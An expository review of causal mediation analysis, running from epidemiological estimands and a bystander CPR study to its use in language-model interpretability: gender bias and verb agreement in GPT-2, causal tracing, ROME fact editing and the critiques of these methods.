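Several researchers have responded by defining effects that don't combine two worlds. An *interventional indirect effect* replaces each person's own M(1) with a random draw from the distribution of M(1) among people with the same background. In the aspirin example, the researcher would withhold the drug from everyone and randomly hand out aspirin at the rate treated patients take it. The effect is the change in recovery compared with handing it out at the rate untreated patients take it.

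A trial could measure this directly, and it would find 0.25 in all three populations above. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (2025) recommends interventional effects when an earlier mediator confounds a later one, because researchers can identify them even when the treatment affects a measured confounder. Without such a confounder, the mediation formula also gives the interventional effect, so the researcher may report the same number with a different meaning.

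In the population of opposites, every individual's pure indirect effect is zero, because nobody who would take aspirin because of the drug benefits from aspirin alone. Yet the interventional indirect effect is 0.25, because the random draw gives aspirin to people who would never have taken it. Nabi and Benkeser (2026), in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, caution that an interventional effect doesn't necessarily represent how a treatment works, and that doctors would rarely assign a mediator at random in this way.

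The *separable effects* approach instead divides the treatment into parts. Robins and colleagues use the example of smoking, with high blood pressure as the mediator and heart attacks as the outcome. Suppose nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, while the other toxins in cigarettes don't affect blood pressure. Then Y(1, M(0)) is the outcome for someone who smoked nicotine-free cigarettes, because they would be exposed to the other toxins but have the blood pressure of a non-smoker. If nothing else confounds blood pressure and heart attacks, the mediation formula predicts this outcome from data on ordinary smokers and non-smokers. Once nicotine-free cigarettes exist, a trial can test the prediction.

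Robins and colleagues point out that Pearl himself justified natural effects with a story of this kind, about a manufacturer's plan for a drug that doesn't cause headaches. Separable effects are defined by that kind of story. They are useful when the treatment really has separable parts, but many treatments have no obvious ones. They also don't fully solve the problem of a confounder that the treatment affects. *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect effect* (2025) argues that separable effects can't validly be interpreted as mediation when there is such a confounder.

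Nabi and Benkeser keep the natural effects and propose making them observable in a single world with a *susceptibility marker*, a characteristic that people have before treatment and that determines what their mediator would be. In the aspirin example, it might be a tendency to get headaches from the drug. If everyone with this tendency would take aspirin when treated, and nobody without it would ever take aspirin, then the marker equals M(1). A researcher who could measure the marker could give aspirin to untreated patients who have it and see how many recovered. All of them would recover if the two halves of the population were the same people, none if the halves didn't overlap, and half if they were unrelated, so a trial could distinguish the three populations. Such a marker is hard to find because it must predict the mediator perfectly, and Nabi and Benkeser don't claim that this is plausible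 in most settings.

Qingyuan Zhao, a statistician at Cambridge, doubts that mediation analysis needs to correspond to a possible intervention on the treatment. In a blog post, *Does causal mediation analysis need to have an interventionist interpretation?*, he imagines a case where the analysis is useful even though the treatment is a single disease-causing mutation, which nobody can divide into parts. A scientist finds that little of the mutation's effect passes through one protein, looks for others, and finds a second with a substantial indirect effect. The scientist then designs a drug that targets the pathway through the second protein and tests it in a trial.

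This seems right as an account of how scientists choose what to study next, but it is a modest defence because the evidence that the drug works comes from the trial. Zhao himself doesn't see how estimates of natural effects could be strong evidence on their own. He also agrees that separable effects have the advantage of coming with a story that researchers can later validate. His main complaint is that some statisticians prove an effect is identified under certain assumptions but don't ask whether those assumptions hold in practice.

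### A study of bystander CPR

Cho and Sohn (2026), in *Do Chest Compressions Benefit the Brain Beyond Restoring Circulation?*, state their assumptions and discuss where those assumptions may fail. They studied 80,784 adults in South Korea whose hearts had stopped outside hospital, to find out whether bystander CPR also protects the brain in some way that doesn't depend on early return of circulation. The treatment was bystander CPR, the mediator was whether the patient's circulation returned before they reached hospital and lasted at least 20 minutes, and the outcome was survival with good brain function.

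Cho and Sohn estimated that CPR raised the chance of a good outcome by 5.24 percentage points. Of this, 4.01 points passed through early return of circulation (a total indirect effect, in the terms used here) and 1.24 points were a natural direct effect. The large mediated share is expected, because about 68% of patients whose circulation returned early had a good outcome, compared with under 2% of the others. Anything that restores circulation more often will therefore have most of its effect that way, and the direct effect was the more informative result. Cho and Sohn also estimated a controlled direct effect, which doesn't require cross-world independence. It was 0.65 points with early return of circulation prevented for everyone.

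Cho and Sohn assume that no confounder is affected by the treatment, but they say that heart rhythm violates this assumption. Ambulance crews record the rhythm only after a bystander may have started compressions. Compressions can change the rhythm, and the rhythm affects both the return of circulation and survival. When they adjusted for rhythm, the natural direct effect fell to 0.67 points and the controlled direct effect fell to 0.36, with a confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.69.

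There are two ways to interpret this. Patients who received CPR may have had better rhythms for other reasons, in which case the adjustment removes a bias and there may be no direct effect. Or the compressions may have improved the rhythm, in which case the adjustment removes part of the benefit the study was meant to measure. Cho and Sohn say they can't tell from their data which is correct. An unmeasured confounder could also explain the unadjusted controlled direct effect if it were associated with both CPR and the outcome, each by a risk ratio of about 2.2. One candidate is the time before compressions began, which the registry doesn't record.

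The study also had a missing-data problem unrelated to mediation. For 70% of otherwise eligible cases, the registry didn't show whether a bystander had performed CPR. Cho and Sohn recalculated the results under a range of assumptions about these cases, from none of them receiving CPR to all of them. The natural direct effect stayed positive, ranging from 0.21 to 1.18 points. They conclude that their results are compatible with a benefit to the brain beyond early return of circulation, but don't establish one.

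## How did mediation analysis enter the study of language models?

Vig and colleagues brought mediation analysis to language models with their study of gender bias. They presented a shorter version, *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2020. Five of its seven authors worked at Harvard, Jesse Vig worked on it at the Palo Alto Research Center, and the seventh, Daniel Nevo, is a statistician at Tel Aviv University. Nevo's CV (2023) lists three years as a postdoc in biostatistics and epidemiology at Harvard and a 2017 paper on estimating the share of an effect that passes through a mediator. He is therefore the most likely source of the statistics, although the idea could have come from any of the authors.

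Statisticians had already tried causal analysis on machine-learning models. In *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, Zhao and Hastie (2019) asked when a model's predictions can support claims about causes in the world. They started from the partial dependence plot, which shows how a model's average prediction changes when one input is set to different values and the others keep their recorded values. Its formula is identical to Pearl's formula for estimating a causal effect by adjusting for confounders. In one example, they trained three models to predict house prices in 506 areas of Boston. The plots suggested that prices barely respond to air pollution until it passes a certain level. The plots show pollution's effect on prices only if the other inputs account for all the confounders and pollution affects none of those inputs.

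According to Vig and colleagues, Zhao and Hastie did some mediation analysis, but only with total and controlled direct effects, and on simple models and datasets. Controlled direct effects have no indirect counterpart, so Vig and colleagues used Pearl's natural effects. Unlike Zhao and Hastie, they drew conclusions about the network itself rather than the world that its training data describe.

### A ratio of pronouns

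For the prompt "The nurse said that", Vig and colleagues compare the model's probabilities for "she", which fits the stereotype of a nurse, and "he", which doesn't. Their outcome is a ratio:

y = P(anti-stereotypical word) / P(stereotypical word)

A value of 1 means no preference, and a value below 1 means that the model follows the stereotype. The treatment is an edit called *set-gender*, which replaces the profession with a word of the gender opposite the stereotype, so "nurse" becomes "man" and "doctor" becomes "woman". The unedited prompt is the reference, or treatment 0, and the edited prompt is treatment 1.

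| Prompt | "he" | "she" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse said that (treatment 0) | 3.1% | 22.4% | 0.14 |
| The man said that (treatment 1) | 31.5% | 2.4% | 13.1 |

The ratio varies a great deal from prompt to prompt, so Vig and colleagues divide each effect by the reference outcome. For the nurse prompt this gives

total effect = Y(1, M(1)) / Y(0, M(0)) − 1 = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

The other two effects have the same form:

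natural direct effect = Y(1, M(0)) / Y(0, M(0)) − 1

indirect effect = Y(0, M(1)) / Y(0, M(0)) − 1

To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they run the model on the nurse prompt but set the neuron to its value on the man prompt. If this raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.21, to use invented numbers, the indirect effect would be 0.21/0.14 − 1 = 0.5. This is the pure indirect effect because the nurse prompt is the reference. The patch still counts as noising if we call the nurse prompt "clean" because it shows the bias.

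The total effect is an odd measure of bias because it can be nonzero even for a model with no stereotypes about nurses. Such a model would have a ratio of 1 for the nurse prompt, but if it associates "man" with "he" at a ratio of 13.1, its total effect is 12.1. When Vig and colleagues checked their prompts with "man" as the subject, the ratio averaged 21.9, so learning ordinary English usage could by itself produce a sizeable effect. Similarly, a neuron that encodes the subject as male would have a large indirect effect whether or not the model stereotypes nurses. One of the NeurIPS reviewers (2020) complained that the paper neither defined bias nor linked the treatment effect to it.

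A second experiment avoids most of this difficulty. It uses sentences from Winobias and Winogender, two datasets for testing whether a system relies on stereotypes to decide whom a pronoun refers to. One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The natural continuation is "was caring" if the model takes "she" to be the nurse, and "was screaming" if it takes "she" to be the farmer. The outcome is the probability of "was screaming" divided by that of "was caring", and the edit, *swap-gender*, changes "she" to "he". Neither noun has a gender by definition, so a model without stereotypes should have a total effect near zero, unless it associates one of the pronouns with caring or screaming in general.

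### Prompts, models and mediators

For the first experiment, Vig and colleagues combined 17 sentence templates, such as "The … cried because", with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts. For the second, they used 160 sentences from the Winobias development set, 130 from its test set and 44 from Winogender. They ran five versions of GPT-2, from a compressed one with 82 million parameters to the largest, with about 1.5 billion. As a control, they also ran GPT-2 small with random weights.

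In the first experiment, the mediators are neurons, meaning single entries of a layer's output, at the position of the profession word. In the second, they are each head's attention weights from the pronoun to the rest of the sentence. Unlike patching a head's output, replacing these weights changes only how much the head draws from each word. The pronoun is the last word of the prompt, and GPT-2's computation at each position doesn't depend on later words, so the computation at every word before the pronoun is the same in both runs. Replacing the weights therefore tests whether it matters that "he" attends to "farmer" while "she" attends to "nurse".

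| Model | Parameters | Total effect, Winobias | Total effect, Winogender | Total effect, professions | Sum of single-neuron effects, professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, random weights | 117M | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.12 | |
| GPT-2 distil | 82M | 0.12 | 0.08 | 130.9 | 6.8 |
| GPT-2 small | 117M | 0.25 | 0.10 | 112.3 | 4.0 |
| GPT-2 medium | 345M | 0.77 | 0.32 | 116.0 | 3.5 |
| GPT-2 large | 774M | 0.75 | 0.36 | 96.9 | 2.1 |
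| GPT-2 XL | 1,558M | 1.05 | 0.34 | 225.2 | 2.9 |

The control shows that the effects come from training. Vig and colleagues also conclude that larger models are more sensitive to gender bias. This is mostly true on Winobias and Winogender, but on the professions dataset the smallest model has a larger effect than the next three in size.

Vig and colleagues calculated the Winobias and Winogender figures after removing sentences with a negative total effect, and then the lowest quarter of the rest. For GPT-2 small, this left 87 of the 160 Winobias development sentences. On all 160, its total effect is 0.115, less than half the figure in the table. The filter also keeps different sentences for different models, though the models rank in the same order without it.

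In the professions data, the effect correlates moderately with crowdsourced ratings of how gendered each profession is (0.35 to 0.45 on a log scale). Vig and colleagues report much larger effects for female-stereotyped professions than for male-stereotyped ones, 129.4 against 15.2 in GPT-2 small, and suggest that society stereotypes women's professions more narrowly. But their list has 130 male-stereotyped professions and only 29 female-stereotyped ones, so the overall average should be close to the male figure. In every GPT-2 model, the reported average is closer to the female figure, so the two labels may have been swapped.

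They also tried a neutral edit, replacing the profession with "person" and measuring the probability of "they". The total effects were much smaller, between 7.5 and 12.5 in the four models from distil to large. This result is hard to interpret because "they" can also refer to a group of other people, as in "The accountant said that they need to pay taxes".

### Ten heads out of 144

In GPT-2 small, a few heads in the middle layers have much larger indirect effects on Winobias than the rest. Vig and colleagues wanted to know how many heads it takes to match the effect of changing all 144 together. There are more than 700 trillion ways to choose ten heads, so they used two shortcuts. The *top-k* method measures each head once and takes the k heads with the largest effects. The *greedy* method starts with the head that has the largest effect, then repeatedly adds whichever head raises the joint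 effect most. Choosing ten heads this way takes 1,395 measurements instead of 144, but it accounts for how the heads combine.

Ten heads were enough, and the first six that the greedy method chose were all in layers 4 and 5. The other GPT-2 models tested this way needed similar shares of their heads, 6% to 8% on Winobias and 4% or 5% on Winogender.

Many of the other 134 heads reduce the effect, so the joint effect of all 144 is a net total. A few strong heads that all increase the effect can match that total, even though they leave out much of what the other heads do to raise or lower it.

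The three strongest heads appear to do different things. In an example that Vig and colleagues plot, one attends to the noun that fits the stereotype, another to the words just after it, and the third to the other noun. Vig had already linked the first head to pronoun resolution in 2019 by looking at its attention patterns. This provides some independent support, though he judged the patterns by eye.

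The greedy method would have taken too long for neurons, so the researchers used top-k in steps of 96. Changing about 4% of the neurons in GPT-2 small had the same effect as changing all of them, and 57% of these were in the embedding or the first layer.

Some of this concentration follows from the design. The embedding counts as a layer here, and it contains 768 of the roughly 10,000 neurons in GPT-2 small, or about 8%. Replacing the whole embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" is the same as changing the word, so these neurons together must produce the total effect. In the experiment, about half as many were enough when the strongest were chosen. The result for heads is more informative, because nothing in the architecture guarantees that ten heads will produce the same effect as all 144.

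### When the parts don't add up

In the long version of the study, Vig and colleagues also compare the sum of the individual effects with the joint effect. For heads on Winobias, the two differ by 0.7% to 11.3%, depending on the model. They conclude that heads work mostly independently and capture different aspects of the bias.

For neurons in GPT-2 small, the individual effects sum to 4.0, while changing all the neurons together has an effect of 112.3. The second number equals the total effect by construction, because once every neuron at the profession word has its value from the man prompt, the rest of the computation follows. Vig and colleagues describe the neurons as synergistic, meaning they strengthen one another's effects. Measuring effects as proportional changes in a ratio may exaggerate this, since two neurons that each double the ratio have effects of 1 separately but 3 together.

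Vig and colleagues found that the direct and indirect effects of each of the strongest heads in GPT-2 small roughly add up to the total effect. The joint direct and indirect effects of all the heads do too. In all but the smallest GPT-2 model, the joint indirect effect is larger than the joint direct effect, so attention carries most of the effect on Winobias.

They call the additivity surprising in such a nonlinear model, and they show in an appendix what it requires. For every prompt,

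Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

In other words, the mediated interaction must be zero. Dividing everything by the reference outcome doesn't change this. To test the condition, they plotted one side against the other for every head and every Winobias example. The fitted line, with an R² of 0.78, had a slope of 1.04 and an intercept of 0.00, close to what the condition predicts.

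This is good evidence that interaction is small on average for this task. It is weaker evidence about individual heads and prompts, because an R² of 0.78 leaves about a fifth of the variation unexplained. The task also favours a finding of small interaction, because most heads barely affect the outcome, and a head with no effect under either treatment can't have a mediated interaction. The total effects are small too, and even a very nonlinear function is nearly linear over a small enough range.

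In the conference version, Vig and colleagues say that they found this additivity in all their analyses and therefore concentrate on indirect effects. That loses little if the interaction is zero, but a researcher who did the same on a task with strong interaction would miss the total indirect effect.

### Other architectures

The reviewer who asked for a definition of bias also suggested testing the method on other architectures, and the long version covers five more models. Transformer-XL and XLNet, which can predict text from left to right as GPT-2 does, gave similar results for attention heads. A few heads accounted for most of the effect, and the direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total effect.

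The results were mixed for BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa. These are *masked* language models, which fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, so they don't directly give the probability of a continuation such as "was caring". Vig and colleagues scored such continuations in six ways. They hid "was" with nothing after it, with "caring" visible after it, or with "caring" hidden as well, each with and without the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text in training. In the large version of BERT, the total effect on Winobias ranged from 0.30 to 0.95 depending on the scoring method, and the effect was concentrated in a few heads under one method but not under another. They suspect that the scoring explains the disagreement with GPT-2. If so, the experiment is weak evidence about whether masked models process gender differently.

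The neuron results were less consistent. In GPT-2, the effect was strongest in the embedding and then dropped quickly, but none of the five other models shared this pattern. In Transformer-XL, the effect rose through the first third of the layers. Vig and colleagues say they have no compelling explanation.

They do see one general trend, that larger versions of the same model have larger total effects, but their own results for the professions contradict it. The effect falls from 3.7 in the base version of BERT to 1.8 in the large one, and from 29.6 to 1.8 between the two versions of RoBERTa.

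### Subject–verb agreement

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the gender study, soon applied the method to grammar in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021). They asked how models choose between "is" and "are" in sentences such as "The key to the cabinets is next to the coins". A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would wrongly choose "are".

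Agreement suits the method better than gender bias in one respect, because the right answer is known. The outcome is the probability of the wrong verb form divided by that of the right one. The edit, *swap-number*, makes a singular subject plural or a plural one singular, which turns the wrong form into the right one. The ratio after the edit is therefore one over the model's error ratio for the new subject, and

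total effect = 1 / (y for the singular subject × y for the plural subject) − 1

If a model prefers the correct verb by 50 to 1 in both cases, both ratios are 0.02 and the total effect is 2,499. Unlike the indirect effects, the total effect is the same whichever prompt is the reference.

Finlayson and colleagues built 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures. When the verb came directly after the subject, total effects in GPT-2 were between 1,000 and 5,000, compared with less than 250 for gender bias. They expected this difference because training directly rewards a model for predicting grammatical text. Larger models didn't have consistently larger effects. Putting one or two adverbs between the subject and verb raised the effect, perhaps because an adverb signals that a verb is coming. Putting a phrase with another noun there lowered it. When they examined singular and plural subjects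 separately in GPT-2 medium, the model always did better with plural ones.

Finlayson and colleagues then measured the pure indirect effect of each neuron and averaged the strongest 5% in each layer. In GPT-2 and Transformer-XL, the effect followed two patterns across layers. It kept rising towards the last layers when the subject and verb were adjacent. When anything separated them, even a single adverb, it peaked in the embedding and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. They infer that these models have two mechanisms for agreement, one of which operates only when the subject and verb are adjacent. XLNet showed a single pattern for all structures, similar to the second, and they conjecture that training on many word orders kept it from developing two mechanisms.

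A simpler explanation may be that the two shapes reflect where the researchers intervened rather than two ways of handling grammar. Suppose that Finlayson and colleagues, following the earlier study, changed neurons only at the position of the edited word. GPT-2 computes its prediction at the last word of the prompt. When the subject is that last word, a change in the top layer directly affects the prediction. When an adverb follows the subject, an attention head has to move information about the subject to the adverb's position, and no heads remain after the last layer. The effect at the subject's position must then fall to zero in the top layer, whatever mechanism the model uses. XLNet would fit this explanation too, because it makes its prediction at a separate position reserved for the missing word, never at the subject's position.

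This objection is weaker against their comparison of neurons across structures. For each pair of structures, they counted how many of the strongest neurons were the same. In layer 21 of GPT-2 medium's 24 layers, pairs that were more similar, by a measure they had built from linguistic features, tended to share more neurons. They chose that layer because it matched the measure best, so the match is partly due to selection.

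Attention heads gave no consistent results for agreement, although they had given the clearest results for gender bias. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) notes that causal studies of what different constructions share still mostly work at the token level and leave attention heads largely unexplored.

### From one method to a general framework

Surveys soon included the idea. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) sorts methods by the kind of explanation they give. For explanations in terms of concepts, such as gender, its overview lists only the natural indirect effect.

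Other researchers extended the gender experiments to models that process images as well as text. *Images Speak Louder than Words* (2024) applies mediation analysis to GLIP, a vision-language model. The study removes gender from the input by replacing "man" or "woman" with "person" in the text, by masking the pixels that show the person, or by doing both. It again measures the pure indirect effect. Separate edits let researchers test whether a component responds to gender in the words or in the picture.

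All of these experiments compare two conditions at a time. The same NeurIPS reviewer doubted that the method would work for treatments with more than two values and asked how one would identify a neuron that encodes one topic out of twenty. Comparing twenty topics in pairs would take 190 comparisons, and a neuron might matter in only some of them. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge that by popularising a method that is easiest to use on binary questions, they may complicate the work of people studying bias, where a more nuanced treatment is often better.

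By 2026, Mueller and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the agreement study, were using mediation analysis to organise the whole field of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour through its internal parts. They classify studies by the type of mediator and measure a mediator's importance by its pure indirect effect. The mediator's new value can come from a second prompt, as before, but it can also be an average over many prompts or a constant such as zero.

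They also propose criteria for a good mediator. One is sparsity, which means using as little of the network as possible. Ten heads out of 144 would satisfy this. Another is selectivity, which means explaining the behaviour of interest and as little else as possible. The neurons in the professions experiment may not be selective, because changing "nurse" to "man" can't separate a stereotype about nurses from the knowledge that a man is "he".

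## What did causal tracing show about where models recall facts?

The studies of gender bias and verb agreement examined how a model chooses between two words. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues investigated where a model recalls facts about the world. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", GPT-2 XL continues with "Seattle". The answer isn't in the prompt, so it must come from the model's *weights*, the 1.5 billion numbers that are set in training and stay the same for every prompt. Activations, by contrast, exist only while the model processes a prompt. Meng and colleagues measured effects on activations but drew a conclusion about weights, and most of the later dispute concerns that inference.

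### Noise on the subject

Their method, *causal tracing*, is a form of denoising that corrupts the input with noise instead of using the usual second prompt. The clean run is an ordinary run on the prompt. In the corrupted run, the researchers add Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, here "The Space Needle". The noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings, enough to hide which landmark the prompt is about. In the third run, they keep the noise but restore the residual stream at one token and one layer to its clean value. They repeat this run for every token and layer to produce a map of effects.

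The outcome is the probability of the correct answer:

total effect = P(Seattle, clean run) − P(Seattle, corrupted run)

indirect effect = P(Seattle, corrupted run with one state restored) − P(Seattle, corrupted run)

The corrupted run is the reference in both formulas, so the indirect effect here is the pure indirect effect, as in other denoising experiments. Meng and colleagues left out the direct effect, which they found noisy and uninformative, and they didn't report the total indirect effect. Their main results therefore don't show whether a state would matter as much if the rest of the network were also clean.

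### An early site and a late site

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, using ten noise samples for each. The average probability of the right answer fell from 27.0% in the clean run to about 8.5% in the corrupted run, and they report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

Two regions of the map had large indirect effects. One was in the last layers at the last token of the prompt. This was no surprise, because the model reads its prediction from that position, and restoring the final state there restores the clean answer completely. The other was in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, which for the Space Needle is the fragment "le". Restoring the single state at layer 15 of 48 at this position raised the probability by 8.7 points on average, nearly half the total effect. (An appendix gives the restored probability as 15.0%,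 which would make the effect about 6.5 points, so the exact size is uncertain.)

To find out which components supplied the information in this state, Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of MLP layers and attention layers separately. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. At the last subject token, the effect of restoring MLP outputs peaked at 6.6 points, when the ten layers were centred on layer 17, while the effect of restoring attention outputs reached only 1.6 points. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more.

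They then tested whether a restored state's effect depends on the MLP layers above it. When they restored a clean state at the last subject token, they froze the MLP outputs at that token to their values from the corrupted run, so that the MLPs couldn't respond to the restored state. This measures the path-specific effect along paths that avoid those MLPs. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of it. Freezing attention instead did not produce this pattern.

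A natural interpretation is that a low-layer state mainly identifies the subject, and the middle MLP layers convert this into information that later layers can use to answer. The result is stronger evidence for the role of the MLPs than the 6.6 points alone, because it shows that the early states' effect on the answer depends on them.

Individual facts vary considerably around these averages. Choosing the best layer at the last subject token separately for each prompt gives an average restored probability of 19.5%. For some facts, a different token is decisive. The model seems to identify the maker of Windows Media Player from "Windows" and the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric from "Mitsubishi". For one musician, no part of the name had much effect, and the model appeared to predict "piano" from the word "performing".

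### From activations to weights

Meng and colleagues used these traces to propose the *localised factual association hypothesis*. Under this hypothesis, a middle MLP layer receives a vector that identifies the subject and outputs memorised properties of that subject. Several such layers add their outputs to the residual stream, and attention in the higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well.

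If this is right, changing one MLP layer should be enough to change a fact. The researchers' method for this, *Rank-One Model Editing* (ROME), treats the MLP's second matrix, W, as a memory that maps keys to values. A key k is the MLP's wide hidden vector, which here represents the subject. The value v = Wk is what the MLP adds to the residual stream. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, the researchers need a new matrix Ŵ that maps the Space Needle's key, k\*, to a new value, v\*, while changing the other stored pairs as little as possible.

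They find k\* by averaging the key over 50 short random texts followed by the subject's name. To find v\*, they adjust the MLP's output at the last subject token by gradient descent until the model predicts "Paris", with a penalty for changing how it continues "Space Needle is a". The new matrix is then

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

where C = KKᵀ records how keys vary and overlap in ordinary text, with the sample keys as the columns of K. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. The added matrix has rank one because it is a single column times a single row. In the simplest case, where C is the identity and k\* has length 1, another key k changes its output by (v\* − Wk\*) times the overlap k\* · k. A landmark whose key overlaps with the Space Needle's by 0.1 gets a tenth of the change, and one with no overlap gets none.

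Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements, to test such edits. For each edit, they checked whether the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, both on the original prompt and on paraphrases. They also checked whether the old answer was still more probable for similar subjects, since an edit that places the Space Needle in another city shouldn't change where the model places other Seattle landmarks. The results for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL were as follows.

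| Method | New answer, original prompt | New answer, paraphrases | Old answer, similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning spread the change to similar subjects, and limited fine-tuning often failed on paraphrases. ROME largely avoided both problems, but each edit works in only one direction. If an edit changes how the model completes sentences about the Space Needle, the reverse statement, about which landmark Seattle is known for, needs a separate edit.

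When the researchers tried ROME at different tokens and layers, it worked best at the last token of the subject, and its performance on paraphrases peaked at the 18th layer, close to the peak in the causal traces. They concluded that they accurately understood where and how the model stores facts.

### How well tracing predicts the best layer to edit

The two peaks match when results are averaged across facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* whether the match also holds for individual facts. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, an edit should work better at layers where that fact's tracing effect is larger.

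They took 652 facts that GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers) could recall and edited each one at several layers. They measured success as the rise in the new answer's probability, divided by the largest possible rise. The correlation between this score and the tracing effect was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero at most other layers. They then tried to predict the score by regression.

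| Predictor of edit success | Share of variance explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 0.016 |
| Layer edited | 0.947 |
| Both | 0.948 |

These figures overstate the contrast. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation among the other layers for any predictor to explain. Layer number predicts the score well largely because it separates the last layer from the rest.

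Hase and colleagues' other experiments make this objection less serious. They also tested MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads an edit over several layers, and two forms of fine-tuning. Besides inserting a false answer, they tried erasing the true one, strengthening it, and restoring the answer the model gave under noise. In the variant closest to causal tracing, they trained the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject. Across all these combinations, the layer alone explained 58.5% of the variance on average. This left more variance for the tracing results to explain, but they added at most 3.2 percentage points. Results were similar with other measures of success, including performance on paraphrases and similar subjects.

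Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with revealing the role of MLP layers at the last subject token, where ROME does work better on average than at other tokens. Their explanation is that tracing identifies where information about the fact is present as the model processes a prompt, while editing depends on where a change to the model would best alter its answer. An edit to one layer may override information that other layers supply.

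Meng and colleagues conjectured that any middle MLP layer can store a fact, which could explain successful edits at several middle layers. But ROME was also highly effective in GPT-J at layers 1 and 25, well outside the middle range. This result counts against using ROME's success to confirm the particular site that tracing found.

Later work on choosing layers has mostly supported Hase and colleagues. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited facts at every layer of three models to find the best layer for each fact, and compared this with using one fixed layer for a whole dataset. On WikiBio, one of their datasets, the success rates were:

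| Choice of layer | GPT-2 XL | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Best layer for each fact | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Best single layer for all facts | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Layer chosen by causal tracing | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The comparison somewhat favours the fixed layer, because in this experiment Datta and colleagues chose it using the same facts they tested it on. But layers chosen on a separate dataset usually worked nearly as well. WikiBio was the hardest dataset, and on most of the others the best single layer scored above 0.95.

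Even when tracing helps, its advantage can be small. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares editing layers chosen by tracing with editing the last three layers, in an experiment on Gemma3 with images and text. Tracing improved each of the three main scores by less than half a point. It scored about four points higher on a finer-grained test of generalisation but more than two points lower on a finer-grained test of side effects.

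Researchers still use tracing to narrow down which layers to edit. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduces the original traces on Gemma-2-2B and edits layers 3 to 10, where the results of freezing the MLPs and freezing attention differ most. But it also directly tests eight candidate ranges of layers, with 1,000 edits at each.

### Carrying a fact and storing it

The claim that the Space Needle's location "is in layer 15" can mean two things. It can mean that, on this prompt, the state after layer 15 carries information that leads the model to answer "Seattle". Causal tracing tests this directly, and a large indirect effect is good evidence for it. The claim can also mean that the weights of layer 15 store the fact, so that the model would lack the fact without them. Causal tracing doesn't test this directly, because it never changes the weights, and the claim is about how the model would behave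 on many prompts if they were different.

Restoring the state after layer 15, for example, could bring back the answer even if the weights of layer 5 supplied the fact, because a later state includes what earlier layers added. Looking at MLP outputs separately reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a middle MLP might only amplify information that an earlier layer retrieved.

Word order also limits what the early site can show. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its state at "le" is the same whether the prompt continues "is in downtown" or "was designed by", and can't be specific to the question about the city. The state may contain the city along with many other properties of the Space Needle, or just enough information to identify the landmark so that later layers can look up the city. Adding noise to the subject removes all of this information together, and restoring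 the state brings it all back.

*KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which describes a tool for exploring and editing facts in transformers, reports causal tracing results for three prompts about the Eiffel Tower in the same model. The largest effect was at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in", and layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of". In a left-to-right model, the first two prompts produce identical states up to the end of the subject, so the shift from layer 16 to layer 20 must come from what happens at later tokens. These are only a few examples, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that the layer with the largest effect is where the model stores the fact.

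Because editing changes a model's weights, a successful edit might be evidence of where the model stores information. Wang and Veitch (2025) tested that inference in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, using truthfulness rather than individual facts. Earlier researchers had used probes to choose 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads, then made its answers more truthful by adding a vector to the output of each chosen head. The same method worked much worse on randomly chosen heads, which seemed to show that the 16 had a special role in truthfulness.

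Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best edit at a given set of heads. At the 16 chosen heads, this edit worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model to be truthful, but it often worked just as well at 16 random heads. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five were each enough on their own, and none of those five had scored well on the probe. The original heads' apparent advantage had come from the weaker editing method.

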